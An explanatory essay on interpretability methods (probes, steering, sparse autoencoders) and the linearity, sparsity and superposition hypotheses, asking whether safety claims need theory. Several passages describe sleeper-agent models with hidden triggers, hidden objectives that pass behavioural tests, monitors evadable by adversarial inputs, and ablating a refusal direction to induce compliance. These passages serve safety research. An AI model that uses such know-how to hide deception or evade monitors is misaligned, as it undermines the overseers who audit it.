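# Does interpretability need a theory of how models represent information?

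## What interpretability researchers measure and change inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output. The developers of a language model choose its architecture, training data and training objective. Training then sets billions of numbers, called parameters, and the developers almost never know what procedure those numbers carry out. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for that procedure in the model's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

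Much of the interest in interpretability comes from safety. Behavioural tests cover a finite set of prompts, so a model can pass them all and still act dangerously on a prompt nobody tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally in one context and harmfully in another, such as when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. With a tool that exposed the relevant computation, researchers would not have to guess the trigger.

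The existing tools assume, roughly, that concepts correspond to directions in a space of numbers, that only a few concepts are active at once, and that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Some researchers want a theory, ideally one derived from how networks learn, to justify these assumptions before anyone bases a safety claim on the tools. Others would judge the tools by what people can predict and change with them.

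### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is a vector that the network computes at a particular layer for a particular input. Activations change with the input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

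Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If h₀ is the vector entering a layer, A the attention module and M the MLP, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector leaving the layer is

h₁ = h₀ + A(h₀) + M(h₀ + A(h₀)).

At any layer, a token's vector equals its initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Later layers take their input from it, so it is a natural place to look for information the model has computed so far.

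Early work examined individual neurons, the single units of a layer, but as Sharkey and colleagues recount, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the coordinates, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. Researchers hope that some directions correspond to features, the properties of the input that the network represents internally. The definition of a feature is disputed. Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly as any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

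### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. They run the model on texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to separate the two groups. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a learned direction and b sets the threshold. It classifies the text as having the concept when the score is positive.

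Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for sleeper agents from pairs of short exchanges. In each pair, the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and it answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the average activation on the "no" versions from the average on the "yes" versions and used the resulting direction to score new prompts. The detector reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt containing the sleeper agent's trigger outscored a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99% of the time. The exchanges used to compute the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

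MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many directions would separate them, so the direction's success does not show that it stands for "danger". This hardly matters if the probe is only used to give a warning, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model is computing. A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but later layers may never use it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising noise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity may explain its success.

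### Changing activations: steering, ablation and patching

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change the activations while the model runs and watch the output.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activation h, giving h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the size of the change. Researchers often compute v as the difference between two mean activations. To steer refusal, Arditi and colleagues took the mean activation on prompts that a model refuses and subtracted the mean on prompts that it answers. Adding this vector moves the model towards refusing, and subtracting it moves the model towards complying. This shows that the direction can influence refusal, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, and the edit may work through a mechanism that the model does not ordinarily use.

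Ablation takes something away. Researchers can switch off a whole component by replacing its output with zero or with its average value, or they can delete a single direction w from an activation:

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model then does worse at some task, the deleted component was contributing to it. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the output by another path.

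Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher records the activation at one layer and token position in the French run, pastes it into the same place in the Italian run, and lets the run finish. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the country that later layers used. Researchers usually measure the shift as the change in the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. Repeating the test across layers and positions shows where the information affects the answer.

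Researchers build circuits from maps of this kind. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. At the latest B, a second head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to the position holding C and raises C's score.

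Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is necessary for a behaviour by ablating it and checking whether the behaviour degrades. They test whether it is sufficient by disrupting everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Circuits that are small and pass both tests are rare. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

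### Decomposing activations with a sparse autoencoder

Someone who trains a probe or builds a steering vector has already decided which concept to look for. That is awkward for safety work, where the concept that matters may be one that nobody thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. In its basic form it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

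- encoder: f = ReLU(Wx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Df + c
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the activation. The matrix W has one row for every dictionary entry, or latent, and each row works much like a linear probe, with b setting the thresholds. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is off when its score falls short of its threshold. The vector f lists how active each latent is. Each column of D is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activity, then adds the results and a constant offset c to produce the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total latent activity. Training could shrink this penalty just by making every fᵢ tiny and every column of D correspondingly long, so designers either fix the columns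 at length one or multiply each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its column.

A toy example shows how the terms interact. The activation is x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three unit-length directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of W are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = (−1, −1, −0.1), c = 0 and λ = 0.2.

1. Wx = (−1, 1, 5).
2. Adding b gives (−2, 0, 4.9), and ReLU leaves f = (0, 0, 4.9), so one latent is active.
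3. The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92).
4. The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98, and the loss is 0.99.

The first two latents could also reconstruct the vector perfectly, with f = (3, 4, 0). But the penalty would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, which makes the loss higher, so training favours the single latent. Suppose the three directions stood for "Spanish", "legal text" and "Spanish contract". The SAE would describe the vector with the one concept "Spanish contract", although "Spanish" and "legal text" together would be just as accurate. This choice depends on the penalty, not on what the network does with the vector afterwards.

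The example also shows a known defect called shrinkage, in which the penalty makes active latents smaller than they should be. The third latent alone would rebuild x exactly at a value of 5, but the loss there is 1.00, slightly higher than at 4.9. Some newer designs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active latents.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers inferred what a latent responds to from the inputs that activate it most strongly. One latent activates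 on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

The researchers also clamped latents, which means holding them at chosen values while the model runs. This is a form of steering that uses a direction from the dictionary. When a user presented "Stop and smell the roses" as a new saying, the model normally replied that it was an old idiom. With a latent for sycophantic praise clamped to five times its observed maximum, the model called the user an unmatched genius.

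A second experiment used ablation on a prompt that required the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Removing the latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers did most to weaken "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", and these latents look like the intermediate steps of the inference. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as expected. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as "somewhat cherry-picked". The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the original prompt, and just three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect, so a researcher who looked only at the most active latents would have missed most of what mattered to the answer.

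### Where the tools stand in 2026

By late 2026 researchers agree that these methods find structure and that intervening on it can change behaviour, but it is less clear how much the methods add over simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs. In one benchmark it covers, on making a model answer in a chosen language, steering with a difference of mean activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the result does not show that the SAE caused this large gap. Barez and colleagues report that supervised methods such as probes also often detect concepts better than SAEs when labelled examples exist. They think SAEs are still useful for exploration, when researchers do not know in advance what they are looking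 for.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent may remain useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong. That may be enough for engineers, but an auditor who wants to certify that a model contains no mechanism for deception also needs the explanation to be right.

The theoretical foundations are still provisional. Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were fairly persuaded that features and superposition (the storage of more features than dimensions) make "a pragmatically useful theory", but that "it still isn't that tested". They also conceded that their training loss is a proxy, since no one has a ground truth to optimise for. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed the lack of solid theoretical foundations for decomposition methods among the field's open problems. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues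 say the linear and superposition hypotheses are still not rigorously proven, and they call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

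## Three assumptions: linearity, sparsity and superposition

The hypotheses that Barez and colleagues call unproven come in several versions, some so vague that no experiment could refute them. It helps to split them into three claims. Linearity is about how a network stores a feature, sparsity is about how many features occur at once, and superposition is about whether the features outnumber the dimensions. A network could store its features as directions and still have more dimensions than features, and a rare feature need not be a direction.

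### Linearity in a weak and a strong version

Most later work starts from the formulation that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each feature i has a fixed direction aᵢ in activation space. When the m features take the values z₁, z₂ and so on, the activation is

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

Features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. Whether a model appears to represent something linearly therefore depends on which features a researcher looks for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Nanda and colleagues, who trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black discs from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that distinguished "my"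 discs from "your" discs reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not store the board linearly.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in 2024 that the hypothesis can mean either that all the features a network uses are linear directions (the strong version) or that some are (the weak version). A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features.

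The weak version, by contrast, can't be refuted. As Lee and colleagues observe, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the "some". The weak version also gives little help to someone studying a new feature, because success with one feature, model or dataset doesn't carry over to the next. GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("a is to b as c is to what?") by adding and subtracting vectors, but under 30% in a larger one.

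Lee and colleagues propose a falsifiable wording of the hypothesis. The researcher names a model, a layer, a feature, a dataset and a tolerance, and claims that some linear map predicts the feature from the activations with an average error within the tolerance. To claim that the model also uses this representation, the researcher needs a separate test showing that intervening on the representation changes the output as a change in the feature would. Few studies are this careful, and the survey lists more papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a method than papers that test it.

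### Addition and scaling

The equation above combines two properties that Chris Olah distinguishes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Composition as addition means that the activation for two features together is the sum of their separate contributions. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger instance of a feature has the same direction but a greater length.

A vector's length can fail to track a feature's intensity even when features add, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model stores dates along a line, with 1990 further out than 1950. Doubling the vector would change the date instead of making the feature more intense, although the vector might still add cleanly to those of other features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls such features "value-coding" and suggests that they may be an exception to linearity in the mathematical sense. Conversely,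 a model could store "Spanish" and "contract" as vectors whose lengths track intensity, yet represent Spanish contracts with a third direction unrelated to either.

Neither addition nor scaling requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Olah thinks that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that researchers would have to start over if addition and scaling failed. Steering, for example, relies on both. A researcher who adds αv to an activation hopes that α will control the strength of one feature and leave the others unchanged.

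### Why superposition depends on sparsity

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features in a plane, whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction, then applying ReLU to set negative values to zero.

| Active features | Activation | Dot products | After ReLU |
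|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes all the interference, which is a feature's effect on the readings of the others. When two are active, the method picks out the right features but halves their values. When three are active, their contributions cancel and the activation is the same as when none are active, so no decoder can tell three active features from none.

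How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If the three features are active independently, each on 5% of inputs, all three are active together on one input in 8,000. If each is active on half of inputs, that rises to one in eight.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks respond to this trade-off. They generated artificial feature values, each of which was zero with a chosen probability, and trained a network to compress the values into fewer dimensions and rebuild them with one linear map, a bias and a ReLU. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

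Without the ReLU, a network never did better by storing more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. Every overlap between two directions then adds to the error. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps.

These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but not that a language model's features are sparse, because Elhage and colleagues built the sparsity into the data. They also said it was very unclear which results would generalise to real networks.

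A neuron that responds to several unrelated features doesn't prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation produces the same effect. If two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating both features by 45 degrees in the plane of those neurons makes each neuron respond to both, even though the features' directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. They therefore reserve the term "superposition" for features whose directions overlap and whose values a decoder can still recover to a stated accuracy.

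### Storing a feature and reading it out

Whether recovery succeeds depends on the decoder. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) accordingly split the linear representation hypothesis into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the equation above. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within some error ε of the feature's value, on every input under consideration. The triangle's features are linearly represented, but they are not linearly accessible if all three can be active together.

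Even when both hold, the direction that stores a feature can differ from the one used to read it, so a probe that detects a feature well can be a bad steering vector. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The probes (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" read both features perfectly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's direction. But adding the "cat" probe to an activation to steer the model would also lower the "happy" reading by 0.94.

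This arrangement works because there are only two features in two dimensions. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d are enough for a larger number of features m, when at most k are active at once. In the bounds below, O(…) means that some constant multiple of the expression is enough, and Ω(…) means that at least some constant multiple is necessary.

- With a nonlinear decoder, d = O(k log(m/k)) suffices. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches, among all feature values that would produce the activation, for those with the smallest total size.
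- With a linear decoder, d = O(k² log m) suffices.
- With a linear decoder, d = Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) is necessary.

For a million features with 50 active, and ignoring the constants, these expressions come to about 495, 34,500 and 6,300.

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the active features push a reading the same way. With 50 active features, their total effect stays below ε only if each contributes less than ε/50. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so making the overlaps 50 times smaller takes 2,500 times as many dimensions.

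A cleverer choice of directions can't avoid this. The table of dot products between every probe and every feature direction has rank (the number of independent rows) at most d. A table with ones on the diagonal and tiny numbers elsewhere must have a high rank, so if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Garg and colleagues use a theorem about graphs to show that 2k others noticeably interfere with at least one feature. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates these k makes the reading wrong.

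At these values of k and m, their lower bound for graded features applies only when the permitted error exceeds 0.79, which is too large to be useful. But they prove the same bound for features that are either on or off, where the decoder only has to put the two cases on opposite sides of a threshold. This version requires k to be below √m, which is 1,000 here. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't help.

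This is a low bar for accessibility, too. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) cautions that a network cannot necessarily make easy use of a feature just because a threshold separates it. (The paper calls such separability a "weak" linear representation, which is not Smith's sense of the word.)

A basic SAE encoder is a set of linear probes with biases and ReLUs, so it faces the same limit. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, infers that language models may pack features more densely than standard SAEs can decode, because the models can decode in several nonlinear steps.

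Vompa also argues that the worst case is the wrong standard for ordinary inputs. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed independently of them, interference partly cancels, and d = O(k log m) is enough for a linear decoder to succeed with high probability. The gap is even wider when constants are included. For the same million features with 50 active, suppose the allowed error is 0.5, just small enough to tell active features from inactive ones. Vompa's formula then requires about 7,600 dimensions for a 99% chance that every feature is read correctly on a noiseless input, while the construction behind the worst-case upper bound needs about 550,000.

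The lower figure is closer to the width of a real model, but it depends on assumptions that trained networks may not meet. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, training arranged the directions according to which features occurred together. The worst case also matters for a safety monitor, because an adversary could search for inputs on which the interference adds up.

Garg and colleagues conclude that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. This holds only if k, the number of features active at once, stays fixed as m, the total number of features, grows. If each feature instead keeps the same chance of being active, a model with twice as many features has about twice as many active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculated that in this case the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and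 that the ratio of features to dimensions is higher when features are active less often.

### Sparsity in the data and sparsity in the SAE

All of this treats k as a property of the inputs. The case for a small k is mostly common sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. But measuring k in a language model would require a list of the model's features, which nobody has.

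An SAE cannot measure how sparse a model's features are, because it is trained to be sparse whatever the data are like. Templeton and colleagues found fewer than 300 active latents per token, but that number depended partly on the sparsity penalty they chose. In SAEs that keep only the k largest latents, the designer sets the number directly.

The penalty can also make the data look sparser than they are. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, so two of the six are active for every object. A large SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, because the penalty can favour combinations, as it favoured one "Spanish contract" latent over separate ones for "Spanish" and "legal text". The SAE would then show one active feature per object instead of two, and nine features in total instead of six.

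Low reconstruction error and readable latents don't rule this out. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith's larger target was the strong feature hypothesis, which goes beyond linearity. According to this hypothesis, every part of a network's computation is a feature, the network stores each feature as a direction, and each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If so, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Elhage and colleagues hoped that listing all of a model's features would help with safety by letting people make claims about everything the model might do, for instance that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain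 circuits.

Smith doubts that researchers can always tell what a model's representation means from the texts that activate it. A program, for example, may count how many times it has repeated a step. The count affects the result but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a model kept such a count, a researcher who studied only those texts would struggle to identify it. Smith also doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts for a model to store. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of all the breeds.

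A deeper objection is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. Smith takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who contrasted explicit representations with tacit ones, which exist only in how the system is disposed to behave. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer a move because a search through many continuations favoured it. A variable stores the preference, but the program may not represent the reasons anywhere. Bacteria behave as though they were trying to maximise their descendants, but nothing inside them represents that goal. Similarly, a language model could behave deceptively through many separate tendencies, with no "deception" direction for an SAE to find.

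These examples show that tacit computation is possible, but not that it is common in language models. AlphaZero runs its search outside its neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Smith also accepts the weak version of linearity and was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind when making the argument. Smith objects to treating a catalogue of features as a guarantee that nothing has been missed. Researchers who find a direction that drives deceptive behaviour have learned something important whether or not the strong feature hypothesis is true, but failing to find one rules out such a mechanism only if the hypothesis is true and the catalogue is complete.

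## The argument that safety claims need theory first

Ruling out a dangerous mechanism is the most ambitious use anyone proposes for interpretability. People also draw more modest conclusions from a model's internals, and some of those need no theory. Take a model that might deceive its users. Researchers could make four kinds of claim about it:

- Presence: the activations at some layer carry information about whether the model is deceiving the user.
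- Control: subtracting a certain direction makes the model deceive less often.
- Reliability: a monitor that reads the activations will keep catching deception on new inputs.
- Absence: the model contains no mechanism for deceiving users.

A few good experiments can support a claim of presence or control, because researchers can create the conditions that both claims concern. But a claim of reliability covers every input the monitor will meet, including inputs nobody has written yet. A claim of absence also covers every way the network could produce deception. A single counterexample would refute either of these broader claims, and no finite number of successful tests can rule out a counterexample.

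Researchers still want to make these broad claims. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features in order to support claims of absence. Templeton and colleagues describe the hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in deployment. They write that this requires the analysis to hold off-distribution, on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

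Governments may also want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compiled 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and argue that such instruments increasingly presuppose this evidence. Behavioural tests can't supply it, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. The claim about what the instruments presuppose is partly Seth and Sankarapu's interpretation, and they concede that a developer may satisfy the letter of a law with documents and self-attestation.

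Looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Barez and colleagues imagine auditors who examine 30% of a model's computation and report finding no deception circuit, even though one may be in the other 70%.

### The argument in five steps

Pieced together from several authors, the case for theory runs as follows.

1. Important safety claims cover untested inputs or assert that something is absent.
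2. Interventions sample only some inputs and some components.
3. To extend the results to the rest, researchers must assume something about how the network represents information.
4. The same tests cannot establish that assumption.
5. So the assumption needs independent support.

"Independent" here means that the support doesn't come from the tests whose results the assumption is supposed to extend.

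### Does safety need such broad claims?

Engineers manage risk by estimating failure rates, adding safeguards and monitoring for problems, and they rarely prove that nothing can go wrong. Interpretability could contribute to safety in the same way. Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A developer could run such a probe alongside other safeguards without claiming that the model is incapable of deception.

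A failure rate measured on a sample applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose a monitor makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident of fewer than 300 failures per million prompts of the same kind. The calculation gives no bound for other kinds of prompts, such as those that contain a sleeper agent's trigger.

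Attackers also deliberately choose prompts that the developer didn't expect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of a group of defences for image classifiers presented at a 2018 conference. Seven of them relied on the same trick, and within months Athalye and colleagues had fully defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh.

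So the premise holds for rare triggers, determined attackers and claims of absence, but not for all of safety. Even Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model has a capability or to bound its bias. Barez and colleagues suggest that auditors limit their claims, reporting that they found no deception circuit among, say, the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component contributes to the output). Anyone can check that claim, but it is weaker than what a regulator worried about hidden objectives would want.

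### How much can interventions cover?

An intervention changes particular components of a model on a particular prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that, by default, the result supports a conclusion only about those components on that prompt, and that researchers need a large set of prompts to draw a more general one.

Covering a model's components is hard because they have to be tested in combination as well as separately. In a model with 1,000 attention heads, a researcher can ablate each head separately in 1,000 experiments. But if either of two heads can produce a behaviour alone, removing just one doesn't change the behaviour. Testing every pair takes 499,500 experiments, and testing every group of three takes about 166 million. Approximations that need less compute and automated agents help, but they cannot cover every combination in a large model.

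The DeepMind report suggests a way around the unlimited number of possible inputs. A model probably wouldn't have developed a sophisticated concept unless the concept was useful somewhere in the training data. A dictionary trained on all of that data could therefore, in principle, find every concept the model has, including those that matter only on inputs nobody has tried. This is a serious reply because it replaces an infinite search with a finite one. But it works only if the strong linear hypothesis is true, so to rely on it, researchers would first need to know how the model represents its concepts.

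### What the extension assumes

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how a claim that a feature is absent can depend on an assumption about how the model represents features. Two features, A and B, share a single dimension, and each is either on or off. The activation is +1 when only A is on, −1 when only B is on, and 0 when neither or both are on. Suppose each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other.

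Suppose a network stores feature A as positive values of an activation and feature B as negative values of the same activation. A linear probe for A can explain only half of the variance in A, no matter how rare the features are, because half of the variation in the activation comes from B. A nonlinear decoder that treats positive values as A and negative values as B explains about 99%. An auditor who recorded only the features that a linear probe reads accurately would miss both, even though the network could use either one after a single ReLU.

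People do extend results without any theory. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In interpretability, the Golden Gate Bridge latent carried over from text to pictures, and a latent for security vulnerabilities responded both to abstract discussion of them and to code that contained them. If that pattern is general, an SAE trained on enough discussion of dangerous behaviour might also detect the behaviour itself. Templeton and colleagues call these observations very preliminary.

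Other results have generalized less well. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often lose much of their effect on tasks related to the ones used to derive them. Without some idea of why a latent carried over from text to images, it is hard to predict whether it will carry over to another unfamiliar kind of input.

Still, the aspirin reply shows that the assumption need not be a full theory. For a deception monitor to be reliable, deception must keep activating the monitored direction, and little else may activate it. Claiming that nothing dangerous is present requires the much stronger assumption that anything dangerous takes a form the tool can detect. Shi and colleagues break this assumption into several conditions for an SAE. The features must be directions with varying strengths, they must be sparse enough to recover, the data must single out the right directions, and the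 features must be visible at the layer under study.

### Can tests support the assumption they rely on?

Running an SAE doesn't show whether those conditions hold, because it returns a reconstruction either way. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, what researchers can find in a model is limited by how they interact with it, and repeating the same tests doesn't remove the limit.

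But experiments can provide evidence about assumptions about how models represent information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, experiments have already shown that the strong version of linearity is false for some models. An assumption that has survived many serious attempts to refute it also deserves more trust than an untested one.

Research on small networks trained on group operations, which generalise arithmetic to objects such as rotations, supports both sides. As Barez and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, which describes groups using matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized pieces into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Wu and colleagues (2025) found both explanations incomplete and gave a broader one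 that included them. Barez and colleagues take this as a warning that careful reverse-engineering can fail to rule out rival explanations. A defender of testing could answer that researchers corrected the earlier explanations. But the correction took three papers on a task whose mathematics people understood completely, and an auditor who had stopped after the first paper would have had no obvious reason to doubt its result.

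If "establish" in the fourth step means proving an assumption for every untested case, the premise is true, but it is equally true of every empirical science. If it means giving good reason to believe the assumption, the premise is too strong. It seems right to make the narrower claim that tests give the least support for kinds of input and structure unlike anything they have covered, which is where these safety claims need the most support. This counts heavily against claims of absence, but less against a monitor that researchers have tried on many varied and hostile inputs.

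### Where independent support could come from

Sharkey and colleagues come close to the argument's conclusion. They point out that SAEs are meant to find features, but that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature. They are also unsure whether superposition is fundamentally true or only a useful way to think. If it is only a useful way to think, there may be better places to divide a network than where SAEs divide it.

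Their remedy is to connect interpretability to theories of generalisation, which try to explain why trained networks succeed on data they haven't seen. The idea is that if the learned structure is what makes a network generalise, a theory of generalisation should say something about that structure. They name several candidates:

- spline theory, which describes a network as many linear pieces joined together;
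- theories of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions;
- the neural tangent kernel, which approximates how very wide networks train;
- singular learning theory, which relates generalisation to the shape of the loss around a solution.

They judged in early 2025 that either these theories had not produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers could easily use, or nobody had successfully connected them to interpretability. Formal theories of causality also hadn't settled what the right units of analysis were.

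Sharkey and colleagues accept that interpretability can progress without foundations and that confused concepts can be useful in practice. This fits the distinction between kinds of claim. A researcher who uses an SAE to generate hypotheses, then tests them by other means, loses little if "feature" has no precise meaning. But someone who claims to have listed all of a model's features needs to say what counts as a feature.

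The demand for theory may also be impossible to meet. According to the DeepMind report, it isn't clear that anyone could develop a mathematical theory that applies to open-ended deployment. The report instead proposes stress tests, in which a team picks a property that a safety argument relies on and searches for cases where it fails. It acknowledges that these tests are better at finding weaknesses than at giving guarantees. But theory wouldn't remove the need for testing, because researchers would still have to check by experiment whether a real network satisfies a theorem's assumptions.

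Theory can replace an assumption that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. Joshi and colleagues give the example of the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some of their concepts. A theorem guarantees that it recovers the concepts, apart from their order and scale, if the differences between the pairs are varied enough. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. An auditor can check the data for that problem before using the tool, and knows what kind of failure to expect if it is there. The guarantee covers only the recovery of the concepts. Joshi and colleagues note that only an intervention can show whether the model computes with them.

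This example involves no theory of how networks learn, so the argument does not show that the support must come from such a theory. It could also come from agreement between methods that make different assumptions, or from models that developers build to satisfy the assumption. Sharkey and colleagues discuss such designs, but report that many attempts to encourage interpretable activations have hurt performance or let superposition back in. The appeal of a theory of training, or "learning mechanics", is that it could also explain why an assumption should hold in models that nobody has examined yet.

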